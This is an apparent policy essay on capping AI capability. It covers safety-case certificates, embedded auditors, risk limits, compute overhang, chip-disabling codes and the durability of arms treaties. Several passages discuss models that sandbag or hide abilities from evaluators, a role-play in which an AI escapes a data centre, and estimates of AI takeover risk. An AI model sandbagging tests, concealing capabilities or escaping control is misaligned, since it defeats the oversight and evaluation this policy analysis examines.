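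*Safety Cases* recommends that a second group of experts write a "risk case" against the system, so that regulators hear both sides, as in a trial. The idea comes from an inquiry into the crash of a British military aircraft, the Nimrod. People who write a safety case can easily overlook a danger, and regulators who read only that document may miss it too. For an AI certificate, the opposing team would mainly try to make the system exceed the ceiling.

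Embedded auditors, who work inside a company with roughly the access of its own staff, could check for things that tests can't, such as training that taught a model to fail or a better version that the company hadn't submitted. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), OpenAI's answers to METR's questions about GPT-5 made METR more confident that its results weren't misleading. But outsiders have to take such answers largely on trust, whereas an embedded auditor can look at the company's records.

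The AI Futures Project thinks people could probably detect sandbagging by training models on the tested tasks and having AI auditors review all of a company's research for attempts to train models to sandbag. This is plausible for a company that hands over all its records, but much less so for a government that keeps a second, secret set. The two sides would also have to agree on the auditors, which the AI Futures Project expects to be harder internationally than within one country.

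Evaluators with access still have to use judgment. Much of the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's October assessment had several plausible interpretations, and METR reports that Anthropic's researchers were unsure too. METR could at least disclose whether its conclusions depended on the missing parts. In a treaty, a foreign government would have to accept conclusions whose main evidence it might never see.

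Certificates would also need an expiry date, because people can find better ways to use a fixed model after it is tested. If these improvements multiply the model's effective training compute by *g* each year, a safety margin that allows for a total gain of a factor *k* lasts ln *k* / ln *g* years. A margin for a fivefold gain lasts about 28 months if effective compute doubles each year and 14 months if it quadruples. Since nobody knows *g* in advance, six months would be a cautious choice.

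Any change to the weights should trigger a new test at once, as should a new tool or memory system, or a combination with another strong model. So should a large improvement in a similar system, since the same method may work on this one. *Safety Cases* recommends continuous monitoring, with regulators revoking a certificate immediately if new evidence invalidates it.

A testing regime might, for example, certify that three teams tried and failed for four months to get the system over the limit, using further training and up to a stated amount of inference compute. It would also record that the teams had found the hidden abilities in 19 of 20 practice models. The certificate would apply to specific weights in specific data centres for six months. It would describe a search, and a thorough search would be good evidence that known methods could not raise the system above the ceiling.

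The more certificates a cap relies on, the stronger the evidence behind each one must be. Suppose five companies each need two certificates a year, and the cap lasts ten years. If each of the 100 certificates has a 5% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance that at least one is wrong is 99.4%. Reducing that chance to 5% would require an error rate of about one in 2,000 per certificate, and no existing evidence about AI testing supports such a figure. In reality the errors would not be independent. If all the testers overlooked the same method, many certificates could be wrong at once, including those of companies that had done nothing wrong.

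A wrong certificate is a serious problem when the system is far above the ceiling and can also prevent people from withdrawing it. A smaller error, such as a system 2% over the limit, is a reason to widen the margin, and the next test will probably catch it if the regime is working. Large errors are probably rarer than small ones and easier to detect, unless the system is hiding its abilities. A ceiling well below the dangerous level would therefore be much safer to certify than one just below it, though the systems it allows would also be less useful.

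### Certifying risk instead

The AI Futures Project would prefer to limit risk directly, if governments could carry this out well. Several outside assessors would have the same access as a company's employees. Each would estimate the chance that the company's work over a coming period leads to an existential catastrophe, and a weighted average of their estimates would have to stay below a threshold. In the project's example, the threshold is 1% a month, and the assessors believe that going from automated software engineering to top-expert-dominating AI at full speed carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover, which the rule could reduce to about 40%.

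A risk limit avoids some of the problems of a capability ceiling. Assessors don't need to give an uneven system an overall score, because they can concentrate on whether its strengths are dangerous. Companies also benefit from using safer but less efficient designs, or from withdrawing a model that misbehaves, neither of which would help them under a limit on test scores. A strong system in a very secure setting might pass where a weaker one with poor safeguards failed. But a risk limit doesn't cap capability, which could keep rising as long as the safety case was strong enough.

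The 1% figure is meant for a short period. Three companies at that rate would have a combined 40% chance of catastrophe over about 17 months, and 97% over a ten-year pause. Keeping the total below 5% over ten years would require a monthly risk of around one in 7,000 per company. The AI Futures Project itself points out that American aviation rules are much stricter, allowing at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

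Nobody could confirm such numbers by counting accidents. By the same arithmetic as before, it would take about 300 months of work without a catastrophe to be 95% confident that the monthly risk was below 1%. Three companies working in parallel would need more than eight years, and would be running the risk throughout. The estimates would therefore come from expert judgment, and the AI Futures Project notes that METR's existing assessments don't include risk percentages. It also warns that companies would press assessors for low estimates, and that a hostile government could use subjective estimates to punish a company it disliked. A limit on the share of computing used for research would be less open to such pressure and abuse, because it applies to all companies equally and violations are easier to prove.

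Assessors would still need to know roughly what a system can do, so untried methods and hidden abilities would be a problem for them too. But they could allow for the uncertainty. If a system might be anywhere between slightly and greatly superhuman, its developer could either show that its safeguards would hold in the worse case or accept a high risk estimate. Under a plain ceiling, inspectors have to decide whether the system is over the line.

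## Pressures to break or lift a cap

Even if inspectors could measure capability perfectly, a cap would last only as long as governments and companies wanted to keep it. A government could break the cap in secret or leave the agreement openly, or all the members could agree to raise the cap before the safety research was finished. How tempting these options are depends largely on how high the cap is set and what people build while it lasts.

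### Stopping at human level or sooner

Plan A caps AI at about the level of top experts so that it can help with alignment research. Some people who want a pause as soon as possible argue that this is the hardest place to stop, because AI would be worth so much by then that companies would lobby fiercely to continue. AI that can speed up safety research can also speed up capability research, probably by more, because capability progress is easier to measure and AI tends to do best at what is easy to measure. Secret research would also become easier, since one person with the latest model might do what used to take a team of PhDs.

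People at a company that plans to stop alone at the last moment have strong reasons to persuade themselves that going on is safe. Stopping would certainly cost the company most of its profits, while going on would only risk a catastrophe that a rival might cause anyway.

The same advocates of an early pause admit that public opinion could reverse the conclusion. Many people already dislike AI, and if it took their jobs, the political will to stop it might grow faster than the money at stake. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that leaders in his team's role-playing games often changed their minds suddenly, for example after an AI escaped from a data centre, and then cooperated to shut AI down, but usually too late.

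Plan A's cap would at least let people keep using the AI systems they already had. In the scenario, only 8% of Americans have jobs by 2036–37, but everyone receives a dividend, which according to *Introducing Plan A* rises from $25,000 a person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. With that income, voters might see little reason to risk building superintelligence. But Plan A would enforce the deal by destroying chips, and voters would have a strong reason to oppose that because their dividend is tied to the amount of computing power.

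### Carlsmith's case for building the brakes

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes on this subject in a personal capacity, wants people to develop the means to restrain AI before they know whether they will need them. He suggests that competition between countries over AI may be more like a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to cooperate as long as it expects the other to. He disputes the common view that it is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does.

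In his example, the chance of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first and 60% if its rival does. If neither rushes, the chance falls to 10%, and the resulting world lies somewhere between what the two countries want. There is a strong case for rushing if the rival is going to rush anyway. If the rival holds back, though, rushing adds 40 percentage points to the risk. To see when that is worth it, give extinction a value of 0, a world led by your country a value of 1, and a world led by the rival a value of *d*, with the shared world halfway between the last two:

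rushing alone = 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

both holding back = 0.9 × (1 + *d*)/2

Holding back is better whenever *d* is more than about 0.11, so a government would prefer to rush only if it thought a world led by its rival was nearly as bad as extinction.

This works only if both governments believe the risk is high. Carlsmith concedes that a leader who doesn't believe in the risk may rush ahead regardless of what others do, and may not even want an agreement. A ten-year cap would have to survive several elections, any of which could bring such a leader to power.

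Carlsmith also thinks long delays are easier to justify than Bostrom's model implies. Bostrom assumed that 2.5% of people die each year, while Carlsmith uses 0.75%, based on about 60 million annual deaths among 8 billion people. In the earlier example, where the risk starts at 50% and research removes a fifth of it each year, the lower death rate lengthens the best delay in Bostrom's model from about seven years to more than twelve. Carlsmith would also give a lot of weight to future generations. He estimates that another year of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He considers this quite achievable for some years, though maybe not for decades.

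His main doubts are practical. Governments can watch data centres, but they can't easily tell whether another country is secretly improving its algorithms. The treaty banning biological weapons had no effective means of verification, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme despite the ban.

Raising a cap safely could be as hard as enforcing it. Within one country, a company can show a regulator its methods without showing its competitors. Carlsmith sees no equally neutral body that could serve the United States and China. Each government would expect anything it showed an international inspector to reach the other government, which could pass it to any secret project. Governments that won't share such information might be able to stop AI development but not agree on when to resume it.

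He also worries that enforcing a global limit could concentrate power dangerously, or cause democracies to lose their lead over authoritarian countries. Overall, he guesses that a large coalition could hold AI back for at least a few years, and that these would be the most valuable years for alignment research.

### Compute overhang

A compute overhang is computing power that builds up during a pause and would allow very fast progress once the pause ended. Plan A would create a large one, because it holds back algorithms while companies keep building data centres. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson uses the plan's own figures, in which compute grows about 100-fold between 2030 and 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. He works out that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, about five times faster.

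| When the deal breaks down | Compute compared with 2030 | Speed of the explosion | Time for what would have taken a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start of 2031 | 5 times | 3 times | 4 months |
| Start of 2033 | 100 times | 25 times | 2 weeks |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | 600 times | 14 hours |

The last row extrapolates very far from a rule of thumb, and some experiments would take longer than the time it gives, however many chips were available. But even the change in the first year would leave governments much less time to react.

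Unused algorithms would pile up as well. Plan A requires companies to publish their research, including methods that governments then forbid as too dangerous. A country that left the deal could start using all the forbidden methods at once. More countries and companies would have enough chips for an intelligence explosion, and each would have reason to fear that another might start one first. That fear would give each a reason to start before the others.

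How much this matters depends on what would have happened without the plan. Davidson points out that if an explosion in 2030 were 99% likely to kill everyone, speeding it up could hardly make things worse. But if a shortage of compute would have prevented an explosion and the risk of extinction were only 10%, the plan could create the danger it is meant to avoid.

One reviewer who largely endorses Plan A replies that speed may not be the main source of risk. The reviewer argues that people should know more about alignment after several years of pause, which would make an intelligence explosion safer, and that nobody has to run it at maximum speed. This reply is good if the deal breaks down late, but weaker if it breaks down in the early 2030s, when compute would be growing fastest and the expert-level AIs would not yet have done most of their alignment research.

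Davidson would rather begin by banning new data centres and chip factories and letting software improve slowly. Governments could later lift the ban, whereas to reverse Plan A they would have to destroy data centres that were already making money. The drawbacks are that hidden projects could copy software more easily than hardware, and that developers might turn to efficient designs whose reasoning people can't read. Kokotajlo considers this alternative very reasonable but still prefers to let compute grow, because nobody can uninvent an algorithm and because developers with plenty of chips could use a safer design that needed ten times as many. Davidson's version would also help a cap, because a fixed stock of chips would slow the growth in the number of expert-level copies.

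### Letting each side disable the other's chips

Plan A's remedy for the overhang is "mutually assured compute destruction". Chips that the United States or China made after the deal would stop working unless they kept receiving codes from the other country. In case someone found a way around the codes, the two countries would also build their new data centres abroad, perhaps in Mongolia for the United States and Canada for China, so that each could seize the other's data centres without attacking its home territory. Kokotajlo assumes the owners would destroy the chips rather than let a rival take them. Both countries would then have roughly the computing power they had before the deal.

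This works only if a government notices a violation and responds almost at once, because even a few days' delay could be too long. Davidson doubts that a government could do this, especially if the violator had expert-level AIs looking for weaknesses in the monitoring. The violator could also copy its models and algorithms to another site before losing its data centres.

His biggest doubt is whether a government would go through with it. Fear of retaliation helpfully stops nuclear powers from attacking each other, but under Plan A it would also discourage a government from punishing a violation. If the United States broke the deal, China could destroy the American data centres only by sacrificing its own, and it would fall further behind. In the scenario, China has a little over half as much compute as the United States in 2040, but only a tenth as much if both are reduced to their chips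 from before the deal. To stop the violator from quickly rebuilding, governments would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would be most of the physical economy.

Friedman adds in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that such exposed and valuable targets could encourage governments to strike first or react hastily to a false alarm. A country whose nuclear weapons can survive an attack, by contrast, has time to find out what has happened. Davidson suggests having very reliable AI systems destroy the data centres automatically if they detect a violation. That would make the threat more believable, but it would also take the decision away from people who might recognise a false alarm.

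Kokotajlo agrees that governments might not carry out the threat. He imagines a new American president who is enthusiastic about AI, and companies that have made some real progress on alignment and say they can now build superintelligence safely. Other countries have doubts, but they won't wreck their economies to stop something they think will probably be fine, so the Americans go ahead. He told 80,000 Hours that this would still be much better than today's race, partly because the other countries would have acted if they had thought the danger was great enough. This is only partly reassuring, because they might also hold back to avoid enormous damage to their economies.

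### Deciding what counts as a breach

A government would also have to decide when another country's research was dangerous enough to justify any of this. In the dispute over continual learning described earlier, the two presidents settle it by bargaining and threats. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, the critique of the AI Futures Project's plan, objects that international agreements are supposed to replace such contests with procedures, as the World Trade Organization does for trade disputes. Governments would want to know what would happen between the first complaint and the destruction of the data centres before putting their economies at a rival's mercy. The critic suspects the plan omits the procedure because any version Washington liked would tend to be unacceptable to Beijing, and neither would let other countries cast the deciding vote.

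The threat could also serve other purposes. If China's economy came to depend less on AI chips than America's did, China might gain by provoking the destruction of both countries' data centres. American leaders who foresaw this might refuse to sign.

Kokotajlo replies that governments would match their response to the danger. They might begin with tariffs or exclude the offender from the next Olympics, and would destroy chips only to prevent something they feared more than the resulting economic damage. The more frightening a project was, the less likely it would be to go ahead. Companies would publish their research records as they worked, so rivals could argue against a dangerous project.

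But this depends on officials judging the danger correctly, and Kokotajlo says his team worries most that they won't. Algorism's *What Plan A Cannot Verify* notes that in the possible failures the plan itself lists, the monitoring usually works but the people in charge explain the warnings away. Kokotajlo thinks any plan for building superintelligence has this problem, and that people who fear it most should support a complete shutdown.

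The missing procedure would be a particular problem for a capability cap because of measurement errors. If a measured time horizon can be wrong by a factor of two, a government could call a high reading for its rival's system a breach and dismiss a similar reading for its own as noise. Written rules about how many teams must repeat a test, and how far over the limit the result must be, would make this harder, though they wouldn't eliminate judgment.

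### How long a pause could last

*Introducing Plan A* expects the slowdown to last only a decade or two. One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement explained that if the treaty will eventually fall apart, slowing AI helps only to the extent that alignment research gets ahead in the meantime. Besides the hidden projects and the better chips and algorithms discussed earlier, *Introducing Plan A* gives two reasons for the time limit. Treaties tend to fail, and delay leaves the world exposed for longer to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other dangers that advanced AI might prevent.

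The team puts the chance that the deal collapses or badly weakens by 2040 at about 50%. If the deal starts in 2030 and the yearly risk stays the same, that risk is about 7%. At that rate, a quarter of such deals would last at least 20 years, and about 3% would last at least 50.

Alexander's evidence that treaties fail comes from nuclear arms control. In 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the first START treaty, which limited their long-range nuclear weapons. It expired in 2009, and its successor, New START, took effect in 2011. According to Meduza's *The last remaining U.S.-Russia nuclear treaty expires in less than a year* (2025), Biden and Putin agreed to extend New START in 2021. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and Arms Control Association's *Multilateral Arms Control after New START* (2026) records that the treaty expired on February 5, 2026. The two treaties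 spanned 35 years, with interruptions, considerably longer than Plan A needs.

New START's end is less encouraging. With three years left on the treaty, Ed Ifft of the Hoover Institution warned that the two sides might waste the time left to negotiate a replacement, and none was ready when it expired. A Carnegie Endowment news round-up cites an Axios report that negotiators were close to agreeing to observe the limits after expiry, though both presidents still had to approve. It also cites a Politico report that Trump would let the treaty lapse.

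Alexander's other example, the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, is closer to a capability cap because it limited how far Iran could enrich uranium. He says it barely lasted two years, which is about right counting from January 2016, when it took effect, to May 2018, when the United States withdrew. The deal broke down because a new US president opposed it, even though international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping within the limits. *Snapping Back and Looking Forward* (Ford, 2025) describes the deal as in tatters and Iran's restraint as over.

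Two failed agreements are a selective sample, since other agreements have lasted. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has been in force since 1970, although North Korea left it. But countries that leave an arms treaty usually need months or years to build enough weapons to change the balance of power. With a large compute overhang, a country that abandoned an AI cap might need only weeks, so the end of a cap could be much more dangerous than the end of an arms treaty.

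### What companies and governments have agreed to

Companies and governments have committed to far less than Plan A requires. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Critics cited this decision in a statement covered by The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). Competition makes unilateral commitments the hardest to keep, because the company has to stop even if its rivals don't.

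Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported in September that the US had announced a regular dialogue with China and a channel for discussing AI incidents. Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should stay under human control.

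On November 30, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact", which Britain will pursue when it chairs the G20 in 2027. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

None of these sets a capability ceiling. A human-control rule covers how people run a system, and a government could claim to be following it however capable the system was. The incident channel might help with a future cap, since governments would need a way to voice suspicions to each other before threatening each other's data centres.
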